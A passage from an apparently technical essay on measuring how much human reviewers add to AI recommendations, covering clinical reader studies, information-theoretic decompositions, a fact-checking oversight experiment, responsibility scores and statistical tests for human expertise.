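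The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The estimate was +0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Perhaps people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out afterwards who was right. But the +0.30 estimate comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

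Berger and colleagues had trial-level results from three studies. In those studies, participants learned to align with a better AI when they had informative signals about it. This raises accuracy, but a person who aligns completely is copying the AI.

### Eight patterns in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* collects seven studies in which clinicians judged cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. They cover knee MRI scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), spinal X-rays and four kinds of endoscopy video. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal endoscopy studies and simulated in the others. Since H, A and D can each be right or wrong, every case falls into one of eight patterns. The counts of each pattern in three of the studies are below.

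| First judgement H | AI's advice A | Final decision D | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 168 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 102 | 9 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 71 | 38 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 12 | 5 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 71 | 45 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 0 | 16 |
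| right | right | right | 947 | 415 | 161 |

The paper derives conditions for performance synergy from these patterns. Suppose first that clinicians never abandon an answer that the AI shares. Performance synergy then requires two things:

- **Human correction.** When the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than the AI.
- **Algorithmic correction.** When the final decision follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than the human.

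Together, the two are also sufficient. For clinicians who sometimes do abandon a shared answer, write n with three digits for the number of cases in a pattern, where 1 means right, 0 means wrong, and the order is H, A, D. Performance synergy is then equivalent to

n₁₀₁ − n₀₁₀ > n₁₁₀ − n₀₀₁

n₀₁₁ − n₁₀₀ > n₁₁₀ − n₀₀₁

The first inequality holds exactly when the final decisions are more accurate than the AI, and the second when they are more accurate than the first judgements. Both follow from rearranging the definition of performance synergy. They help to locate a failure but can't explain its cause.

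Performance synergy appeared in three of the seven studies: the spinal X-ray study, the endoscopy study of ulcerative colitis and the colorectal study. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction failed in the four without synergy. The clinicians' first judgements were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in the three studies with synergy. The AI was more accurate in the other four, as one would expect from the 2024 meta-analysis.

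### How informative the overrides were

The counts from each study can also be used to calculate the mutual information between whether the AI was wrong and whether the final decision differed from its advice, which the paper does not do. The calculation starts from a cross-tabulation of the two. With yes-or-no answers, a right decision after wrong advice must be an override, as must a wrong decision after right advice.

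The MRI readers received wrong advice 306 times and overrode it 203 times. They received right advice 1,242 times and overrode it 249 times. Before we know the reader's decision, the uncertainty about whether the AI was wrong is 0.717 bit. The AI was wrong in 45% of the 452 overrides, which leaves 0.993 bit of uncertainty, and in 9% of the 1,096 acceptances, which leaves 0.450 bit. The weighted average is 0.608 bit, so knowing whether the reader overrode the advice reduces the uncertainty about the AI's errors by 0.109 bit.

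This figure equals the added information I(Y;D|A) if AI errors and reader overrides are equally frequent, and coincide equally often, whichever answer the AI recommends. The published counts pool both answers, so nobody can check this condition from them. The pooled figure would be too high if the AI's positive findings were much less reliable than its negative ones and readers overrode positive findings more often, regardless of the case. Other imbalances could make it too low.

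The next table gives the results of this original calculation. The last column shows the part of the information that is unique to D under minimum mutual information, also assuming that both labels are equally common.

| Study | H right | A right | D right | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Information (bits) | Unique part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 0.109 | 0 |
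| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 0.011 | 0 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 0.053 | 0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 0.061 | 0 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 0.164 | 0.094 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 0.129 | 0.126 |

The MRI and ECG readers both ended three or four percentage points less accurate than their AI, and the unique part is zero for both. But the MRI readers' overrides were about ten times as informative. They overrode 29% of recommendations, and those contained two thirds of the AI's errors. The ECG readers overrode 21%, which contained 29% of the errors, not much more than a random selection would.

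The MRI readers thus resemble the suspicious reviewer in the four-reviewer example, except that they changed more recommendations from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their result of 0.109 bit is also close to the colorectal endoscopists' 0.129 bit, although the endoscopists improved their AI's answers rather than making them worse.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ECG readers wrote their diagnoses as free text, so two wrong diagnoses can differ. A reader who rejected the AI's wrong answer and wrote another wrong one still counts here as having accepted the advice. The ECG figure of 0.011 bit shows that these readers seldom replaced a wrong answer with the right one, but they may have questioned the AI more often than the counts suggest.

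### Who kept their first judgement

When a radiologist and the AI disagreed about an MRI scan and one of them was right, the radiologist kept their first answer 87% of the time. The radiologists kept 91% of their right answers, as an overseer should, but also 84% of their wrong ones. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists kept 90% of their right answers but only 19% of their wrong ones, and this selectivity explains most of their success. The ECG readers were between the two groups in selectivity, keeping 86% of their right answers and 59% of their wrong ones.

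The paper interprets the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But its counts better fit the opposite problem, too little deference to the AI. Across those four studies, clinicians kept a wrong first judgement despite right advice 1,339 times, about eight times as often as they gave up a right one for wrong advice (169 times).

This is partly because an AI that is more accurate than the human is right in most of the disagreements where one of them is right. A clinician who always keeps their first judgement will then fail the human-correction condition, however little the AI influences them. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence about the human's state of mind.

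Repeating the calculation with the clinicians' first judgements (H) in place of their final ones (D) estimates how many bits of information they could have added with their first answers alone, under the same assumptions about labels. This estimate can then be compared with the one for their final judgements.

| Study | Information in first judgements (bits) | Information in final decisions (bits) |
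|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| ECG | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.177 | 0.330 |

After seeing the AI's advice, the MRI readers lost a little of the information they had that the AI lacked. The ECG readers had almost no such information to begin with. Before seeing any advice, they were right on 71% of the readings where the AI was right and 33% of those where it was wrong, so they and the AI mostly struggled with the same ECGs.

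The X-ray result is more surprising, since the final decisions carry nearly twice as much information as the first ones. Combining only the recorded H and A could not produce that much information. The orthopaedists may have looked at the image again after a disagreement. They may also have known from the start which of their answers were guesses, and given those up first. A yes-or-no record of H doesn't show which answers were guesses, so a review log should store the reviewer's confidence along with the first judgement.

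The original colorectal study did record confidence. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists 504 videos of lesions, once without the AI's diagnosis and once with it. The AI's advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists weighed their own opinion and the AI's by how reliable each seemed in that case.

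The endoscopists' two viewings were at least two weeks apart, to keep them from remembering their first answers. People sometimes disagree with themselves when they watch the same video again, so some of the changes of mind probably had nothing to do with the AI. In 173 cases, H and A were both right and the final decision was wrong, and in 245 cases both were wrong and the final decision was right. The endoscopists could also answer "uncertain", so a departure from the AI was not always the opposite diagnosis. A comparison group that watched the videos a second time without advice would have shown how many changes to expect anyway.

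### Why the counts deserve caution

The totals often disagree with the numbers of readers and cases stated in the same paper.

| Study | Judgements implied by the stated design | Judgements in the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 = 1,440 | 1,548 |
| ECG | 21 × 20 = 420 | 840 |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 × 12 = 84 | 288 |
| Three endoscopy studies together | 274 × 90 = 24,660 | 13,965 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 21 × 504 = 10,584 | 10,580 |

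Earlier papers on the same data explain most of the gaps. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues describe the X-ray study as having 16 readers and 18 images, which gives exactly 288. They also report that only 95 of the endoscopy participants finished every case. The ECG readers revised their diagnosis twice, once after the AI's answer and once after an explanation, so each case probably appears twice in the counts. The MRI total remains unexplained, because the 14 readers reported in *Five Degrees of Separation* would give 1,680.

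A more serious problem is that the studies contain few separate AI errors. If all 16 orthopaedists saw the same advice, the 64 wrong recommendations in the X-ray study come from four images. By the same reasoning, the AI misdiagnosed six ECGs in the ECG study and misjudged about five or six videos in each of the three related endoscopy studies. The X-ray readers' catch rate of 86% may depend as much on those four images as on the readers.

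The plug-in bias is small by comparison, at most 0.003 bit for any of the studies. The 0.011 bit for the ECGs would pass a significance test if the 420 judgements were independent, but all the catches come from six ECGs, so that test means little. Clustered resampling of readers would not be enough, because the cases need resampling too, and four images allow hardly any variation. The X-ray study plausibly ranks above the ECG study, but the exact number of bits is unreliable.

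### What a second reader can do with a disagreement

If the MRI readers' disagreements with the AI contain real information, a hospital should be able to use it. Cabitza and colleagues tested something close to this in *Five Degrees of Separation*, using the recorded first judgements to simulate a procedure. If the first reader and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second reader who has seen neither answer decides the case.

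| Procedure | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Reader judges first, then revises | 77% | 66% | 88% |
| Second reader settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% |
| Reader sees the AI's answer first | 84% | 82% | – |

For the MRI scans, accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, which was higher than the AI's accuracy alone. The radiologists had known something useful about the AI's errors, but the usual arrangement, in which they settled their own disagreements, had wasted it. For the ECGs, the same procedure was less accurate than the AI alone. This fits the finding that those readers' first judgements contained almost no information, and the second reader was no better at the task than the first.

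The last row shows a possible drawback of recording H. In both studies that compared the two orders, readers who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who had to answer before seeing it. The ECG study compared randomly assigned groups and found a gap of 16 points. The heart-sound trial also found no benefit from judging first. Making reviewers answer first produces better evidence about their judgement, but these results suggest it may lead to worse decisions.

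*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* found that some of the MRI readers who judged before seeing the AI's advice did worse with explanations. Their accuracy was 84–85% when they saw only the AI's answer and 73–80% when they also saw a map of the image regions behind that answer. The difference was not statistically significant, but readers who saw the map abandoned right answers for wrong advice significantly more often. These readers got no feedback, so the result resembles the negative estimate for explanations alone.

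### Human raters and an AI fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which researchers chose which cases people saw, to get more out of human judgement. The aim was "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including ones that may surpass human experts. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, with reference answers from high-quality raters.

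The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid samples that agreed with the majority. The human raters were online workers without special training in fact-checking. Alone, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual people on 75.1%. A majority vote among the people who had rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

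On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was instead more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Leaving the confident cases to the AI and these 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the true improvement may be a little smaller.

The decomposition also depends on which cases a log contains. If accurate and inaccurate sentences were equally common and errors fell evenly on both, the lower limit on the people's unique information would be zero over all 1,918 sentences, because they were less accurate than the AI. Under the same assumptions, the same people would have at least 0.10 bit of unique information on the 280 uncertain sentences, for any nonnegative formula that keeps the three equations.

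In a second round, separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, the help did not measurably reduce accuracy (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

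Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were even more accurate when the AI was right (86%), but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer's interface can therefore encourage over-reliance by showing the AI's recommendation too prominently, even when the underlying evidence is useful.

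The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote among raters who saw only the evidence. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part in this one. By a later round, individual unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

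Higher accuracy came with lower coverage. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. The other 125 or so, more than half of its errors, were high-confidence answers that no one checked. An organisation that adopted this system would need to plant errors or run random checks among the high-confidence cases to learn anything about them.

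The assisted and unassisted raters were separate groups, so the experiment cannot show whether a particular rater abandoned a correct answer. Jain and colleagues could find out by asking raters for a verdict before showing them the AI's work. They could also have a randomly chosen group skip this step, to check whether the extra question changes raters' accuracy.

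## Measures of human contribution that do without the decomposition

Engineers, statisticians and economists have developed ways to measure what a person adds to an automated system, mostly without using PID. One method needs only the recommendation A and the final decision D from the review log, another also needs the correct answer Y, and a third needs all of these and the severity of each kind of mistake.

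### Responsibility as what the AI leaves open

A measure of human responsibility came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. US policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has promoted the idea of meaningful human control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that designers have lacked a way to measure such control, and that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person affects the outcome. In the letters used here, their measure is

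Resp(D) = Ent(D|A) / Ent(D)

One measure of human contribution is the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the recommendation is known. It is 0 if the recommendation determines the decision and 1 if the two are independent. Calculating it doesn't require the outcome Y, so it works even for rejected job applicants, whose outcomes aren't observed.

In the four-reviewer example, half of the final decisions are "bleed", so Ent(D) is 1 bit and the score equals Ent(D|A). The copier scores 0. The careful and whimsical reviewers tie at 0.469, as they did on SURD's causality leak, which is the same quantity here. The suspicious reviewer scores highest, at 0.722, although their decisions are no more accurate than the copier's.

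The tie between judgement and whim follows from an assumption in the model. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no internal noise, so they credit all the remaining uncertainty to the human. That is defensible if the question is who caused an outcome. If the whimsical reviewer overturns a correct flag and the patient suffers, that reviewer caused the harm. As evidence of scrutiny, however, the score is poor, and a standard identity shows how poor:

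Ent(D|A) = I(Y;D|A) + Ent(D|A,Y)

The first term on the right is the added information, and the second is variation in the decisions unrelated to the truth. Added information makes up 30% of the careful reviewer's score, 12% of the suspicious reviewer's and none of the whimsical reviewer's.

The formula also fails for a coding agent when every prompt proposes running a command. The recommendation never varies, so Ent(D|A) equals Ent(D), and a user who approves 97% of prompts gets a responsibility score of 100%. The general version of the measure conditions on everything the automation sensed and inferred, which would include the content of the command, but few commands recur often enough in a log to estimate that conditional entropy.

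Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which an operator and a classifier each observe a different noisy feature of a possible target. The operator combines the two sources optimally. Each one's sensitivity is the distance between its average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. When the classifier's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero.

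In this model, an operator who must authorise each attack can get the same score as one who only has to stop the wrong ones, because the formula includes the recommendation and the outcome but not who had to act. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores time. It also assumes stable behaviour, which Anthropic's testers did not show.

### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a quality-control worker who accepts or rejects items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. The experimenters gave half of the students a larger overlap, which made their task much harder.

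A red or green square showed how a classifier had labeled each item. Every student completed 100 trials with a classifier that was right on 87% of both defective and intact items, and 100 with one that was right on 69%. Students lost points for mistakes, and they lost the most points for accepting a defective item.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two versions of the more sensitive classifier. One was the same as before. The other was set to avoid missing defects, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. The table compares the average measured responsibility with the score of an ideal participant who makes the best use of both sources.

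| Experiment | Student's task | Classifier | Ideal score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harder | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Harder | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | Easier | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Easier | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Harder | 87% accurate | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Harder | Set to avoid missed defects | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model predicts behaviour. It predicts the order of the conditions well, but a consistent overshoot does not lower a correlation. Students with the harder task and the accurate classifier scored more than 30 points above the ideal in both experiments.

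Those students and the classifier had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, or roughly 84% correct instead of 87% if errors are balanced. A student who accepted every classification would have made fewer mistakes but had a responsibility score of zero. An auditor who treated a higher responsibility score as better oversight would therefore have preferred the worse decisions.

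The students also rated their own contribution. Across the six conditions, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with measured responsibility. However, a further analysis suggested that the ratings depended most on how good the classifier seemed. Reviewers' ratings of their own contribution are therefore weak evidence of whether their overrides are right.

### Swapping decisions between similar cases

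If the log records the truth, Y, an auditor can test directly whether the human's departures from the AI are related to it. Added information is zero exactly when D and Y are independent given A, and the auditor can test for that independence without estimating an amount of information.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed such a test for expert predictions in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The null hypothesis is that the expert's judgement D gives no information about the outcome Y beyond what is in X, the inputs available to an algorithm. If X is a single algorithm's prediction A, the hypothesis becomes I(Y;D|A) = 0.

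The choice between A and the full inputs X matters for oversight because a reviewer who interprets the same inputs better than the AI adds information beyond A but not beyond X. In principle, an organisation could replace that reviewer with a better algorithm. If the reviewer adds information beyond X, no algorithm trained on those inputs can capture all of it.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. The test has four steps:

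1. Pair patients whose nine inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two admission decisions but leave the outcomes in place.
3. Count the decision errors in the altered data.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and find the share of altered data sets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the physicians know nothing relevant beyond the nine inputs, either decision could equally well have gone to either patient, so swapping the decisions does not systematically change the number of errors. If nearly every data set with swapped decisions has more errors than the real one, the physicians must have distinguished between patients with the same nine inputs.

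A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and received different decisions. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 44 met both conditions. Swapping would have added errors in 42 of them and removed errors in 2. If swapping were equally likely to add or remove errors in each of the 44 pairs, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the physicians would be below one in ten billion. Alur and colleagues report p < 0.001 because 1,000 repetitions are too few to resolve a smaller p-value.

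The physicians passed this test despite low accuracy. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission, whereas the physicians sent home about 1%. At a threshold that missed as few of these patients as the physicians did, the score was right for 53% of patients. The physicians' low accuracy mostly reflects a reasonable preference for admitting too many patients over missing a dangerous bleed.

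### What a rejection means

The four reviewers show how the test behaves when X is just the recommendation. If an auditor randomly sorted the 1,000 scans into 500 pairs, each made up of two scans with the same recommendation, the pairs that affect the result would, on average, divide as follows.

| Reviewer | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 |
| Whimsical | 14 | 14 |
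| Careful | 62 | 2 |
| Suspicious | 70 | 10 |

The careful and suspicious reviewers pass easily, and the other two do not. With so few possible recommendations, the auditor doesn't need pairs, because the earlier shuffle within recommendation groups uses the same logic and more of the data.

Closely matched pairs become scarcer as inputs get richer. Among all 1,808 possible pairs of emergency patients, the two patients' inputs differed in 265. Alur and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rate of false rejections, but small departures from exact matching can raise it sharply. If the chance of a swap in the worst pair were 50.1% instead of 50%, the limit for 1,808 pairs would rise from about 5% to nearly 90%. The true error rate could be far lower, but the result from the 1,000 exact pairs is more convincing.

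Even with exact pairs, a rejection does not necessarily show human judgement. Matching on nine inputs does not remove differences between the three hospitals, and those differences could create the same false signal that pooling easy and hard scans did earlier.

Admission may also affect the outcome. An admitted patient might have a procedure that they would not have had if discharged, which would make the decision to admit look better informed than it was. Separate specialists usually decided on these procedures, and the data included readmissions, so the problem is probably smaller here than in many logs. Alur and colleagues list decisions that influence outcomes as a limitation of their method.

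### Advisers who act on what they learn

That limitation is central when the human's job is to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where advisers worked alongside an algorithm that identified students at risk. The advisers logged what they did in each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 interventions such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling.

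They call an action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information made the action more helpful. In one case based on a real student, an adviser learned that a medical condition prevented the student from walking far and built a schedule with nearby classrooms.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that a log of inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish all this. Suppose students who receive a certain recommendation get better grades. Perhaps the recommendation helps everyone and advisers give it out at random, or perhaps it does nothing and advisers give it to students who would have done well anyway. Both explanations can produce identical data, as with the two radiologists whose logs matched on every line.

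A dependence between action and outcome, given the inputs, is still a necessary condition, unless two effects cancel exactly. If the test finds this dependence, then under their causal model the action changed some students' outcomes, or the advisers used information the algorithm lacked, or both. The association can be negative, because advisers often help students who are already in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues therefore ran each test in both directions. The original test detects only decisions that match outcomes, so it would miss a reviewer who reliably overrides correct recommendations.

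Five interventions were significantly associated with outcomes after correction for multiple testing. Helping a student plan their degree was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, asking a student to make an appointment and raising problems with degree progress were associated with lower grades.

These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 logged interventions, so the study estimates that two thirds of all interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. That estimate goes further than the test supports, because a significant result for a type of intervention can come from a minority of well-chosen cases. The study itself also raises an alternative explanation, that students who already plan to return may be more likely to ask for schedule advice.

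The matching was also weak because the algorithm's past risk scores were unavailable. The study instead matched students on their current semester and on characteristics recorded when they enrolled. An adviser who reacted to last term's grades would therefore appear to be using special knowledge, even though an algorithm could easily be given those grades. The advisers' notes are better evidence of discretion because they describe students' personal circumstances, money problems and engagement, which are harder to find in administrative records.

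### What a failure to reject leaves open

Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. In the emergency data, a test with 100 pairs had a p-value of 0.061, because only six pairs could affect the result, five of which favoured the physicians. The expertise was there, but 100 pairs were too few to establish it at the usual 5% level.

This problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the careful reviewer kept the same habits while the AI improved from 80% to 99% accuracy, about four of the 500 pairs would affect the result, instead of 65. Even if all four favoured the reviewer, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Schechtman and colleagues note the same difficulty with rare interventions and very common outcomes.

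An auditor who finds no dependence should report how many pairs could have revealed it. If there were 60 such pairs and they split evenly, the reviewer probably adds little. Three pairs would be too few to tell, and the auditor would need to seed errors. Detecting a reviewer who just copies the AI takes no test, because a long log with many AI errors and no overrides is already strong evidence of copying.

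### What the information is worth

A significant test doesn't show whether the reviewer is worth having. For that, an auditor needs to know what follows from each decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, start from a stated decision problem: the possible states of the world, the available actions and a payoff for each combination. Let R(V) be the highest average payoff that someone could achieve by seeing V and using it perfectly. The value of the reviewer's decisions beyond the AI's recommendations is then

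R(A,D) − R(A)

To estimate it, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict Y from A and another to predict it from A and D, choose the best action under each, and average the difference in payoff. Testing the models on their training data unfairly favors the one with more inputs, for much the same reason that plug-in information estimates are too high, so they advise cross-validation.

The value of the four reviewers depends heavily on the payoff, and the table uses three payoffs. The first counts correct answers. The second is a quadratic score for probability forecasts, equal to 1 minus the squared error. The third is the payoff for the surgeon from the earlier example, who operates only when the chance of a bleed is above 85%. We assume the surgeon gains 3 points for operating on a patient with a bleed, loses 17 for operating on one without, and gets 0 for not operating, which makes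 85% the break-even point.

| Reviewer | Extra correct answers per 1,000 scans | Gain in quadratic score per scan | Surgeon's gain per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whimsical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 60 | 0.040 | 150 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 0.023 | 200 |

The careful reviewer is better for a hospital that counts errors, but the suspicious reviewer is more useful to the surgeon, who loses heavily from each needless operation. The chance of a bleed is 87.5% when the suspicious reviewer confirms a flag and 86.7% when the careful reviewer does. Choosing by added information would have wrongly led the surgeon to the careful reviewer, who adds 0.140 bit, compared with 0.087 bit for the suspicious reviewer.

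An auditor who doesn't know the stakes can repeat the calculation for every possible threshold. Guo and colleagues compare AI models this way, relying on a theorem that links a full set of thresholds to the Blackwell order. For these two reviewers, the curves cross, so neither reviewer is better for every user.

### Deepfakes, X-rays and house prices

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They first stated how confident they were, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was about 65% accurate. The payoff was again the quadratic score, and the full value was what an ideal user could gain from all the recorded answers, the AI's predictions and seven features of the videos.

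The AI's predictions held about 65% of that value, people's unaided answers about 15%, and their answers after seeing the AI about 30%. So most of the information in the AI's predictions did not reach the final answers.

Guo and colleagues conclude that people relied on the predictions without processing the information in them. Their evidence is that video features such as a flickering face would have improved the assisted answers almost as much as the unaided ones. That suggests people made little more use of those features after seeing the AI's predictions, but the same result could occur if people often ignored the AI or adjusted their answers haphazardly. Plain copying can't explain the figures, because copied answers would have held the same 65% as the AI's. Differences in how people use a percentage scale may have lowered the human figures, since the analysis pooled everyone's answers.

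None of the three percentages shows what people added to the AI, just as the separate values of I(Y;A) and I(Y;D) do not determine the added information. The information in the assisted answers could all be within the AI's 65%, or it could supply some or all of the missing 35%. An auditor would have to calculate R(A,D) − R(A) to find out.

In their chest X-ray example, they did calculate what human judgements could add. Combining radiologists' reports, written without the AI, with the output of each of five AI models increased the value available for predicting heart problems confirmed by blood tests. For oversight, these reports correspond to H, so they show a potential contribution, not an actual one.

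A house-price experiment with 421 people shows how large that gap can be. Guo and colleagues built two AIs of nearly equal accuracy, but one could use two features that participants had no way to interpret. That AI could in theory reduce people's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other. The actual reductions averaged 6.2 and 6.0 points over all conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The more informative AI helped clearly more only when an explanation highlighted where it had information that people tended to miss.

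The actual reductions were larger than the theoretical ones because they were measured against people's first guesses, while the theoretical reductions were measured against the best possible use of those guesses.

### How an informed reviewer lowers accuracy

The Bayesian framework of Amin and colleagues makes the difference between having information and using it well precise. Their central theorem covers squared loss, log loss and related measures. It compares a human alone with the same human assisted by an AI, but the algebra also works with the roles reversed, which suits oversight:

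Loss with A used perfectly − loss from the actual decisions = value of D beyond A − penalty for misuse

The penalty is the average distance between the actual decision and the best one possible from A and D together. If it exceeds the value of the new information, the review makes decisions worse. The next table applies this to the four reviewers with squared loss, treating a signed "bleed" as a forecast of 100% and "no bleed" as 0%.

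| Reviewer | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| Whimsical | 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| Careful | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Suspicious | 0.023 | 0.063 | −0.040 |

Even the copier receives a penalty, because signing "bleed" expresses certainty when the flag justifies only 80% confidence. The suspicious reviewer ends up with the same net result because they have useful doubts but act on them too often.

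The MRI readers from the earlier clinical comparison did worse than their AI in this way. If we again assume that errors and overrides fall evenly on both labels, their decisions held new information worth 0.026 in squared loss, but their penalty was 0.056 larger than if they had accepted every recommendation. The difference of 0.030 equals the three percentage points of accuracy they lost relative to the AI. Telling these readers to look harder might not help much, because the larger problem was how they acted on their doubts.

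Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, one cause of misuse, in detail. It occurs when a person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it is based on the same facts as their own judgment. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Their model measures this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. Even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that a weak AI makes the human worse, because the double counting outweighs the new evidence. For a human whose evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, with an overlap of 0.67, the human and AI together beat either one alone only if the AI's evidence is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise as the human's. A weaker AI does harm, and a stronger one does better alone. These numbers depend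 on normally distributed evidence and a human who never learns from feedback, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict when a real reviewer becomes unnecessary.

The overlap coefficient also depends on how the human's and the AI's errors vary together once the truth is fixed, which several redundancy measures miss. For the two earlier reviewers who were each right on 90% of scans, the same ratio would be 1 for the one who copied the AI and 0 for the one with independent errors, whereas BROJA gives both the same redundant information. An auditor interested in independence could therefore measure shared errors directly.

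### Questions that still need a decomposition

These measures are enough for most decisions about a review process. An auditor can test I(Y;D|A) to find out whether a reviewer adds any judgement about the truth, and report how many AI errors the reviewer caught and how many correct recommendations the reviewer overturned. The auditor needs payoffs to decide whether to keep paying for the review. The responsibility score gives a first indication of who controlled an outcome, though seeded errors give a better one.

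Much of the decision about what information to pass on can be made without PID, using two conditional quantities that don't require a redundancy measure. Suppose a hospital sends the ward only the signed reports and leaves out the AI's flags. The ward loses I(Y;A|D), which is 0.002 bit with the careful reviewer, 0.087 bit with the suspicious one and 0.105 bit with the whimsical one. If I(Y;D|A) is zero, as it is with the whimsical reviewer, the ward would do as well with the flags alone as with both.

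The decomposition adds something when both quantities are above zero and the auditor doesn't know who will use the results. The two quantities are equal for the suspicious reviewer (0.087 bit each) and for the reviewer who only clears flags (0.069 bit each). Under BROJA, the suspicious reviewer's contribution is entirely synergistic, while the clearing reviewer's is entirely unique. This difference matters in practice because the better single source depends on the user's stakes only with the clearing reviewer.

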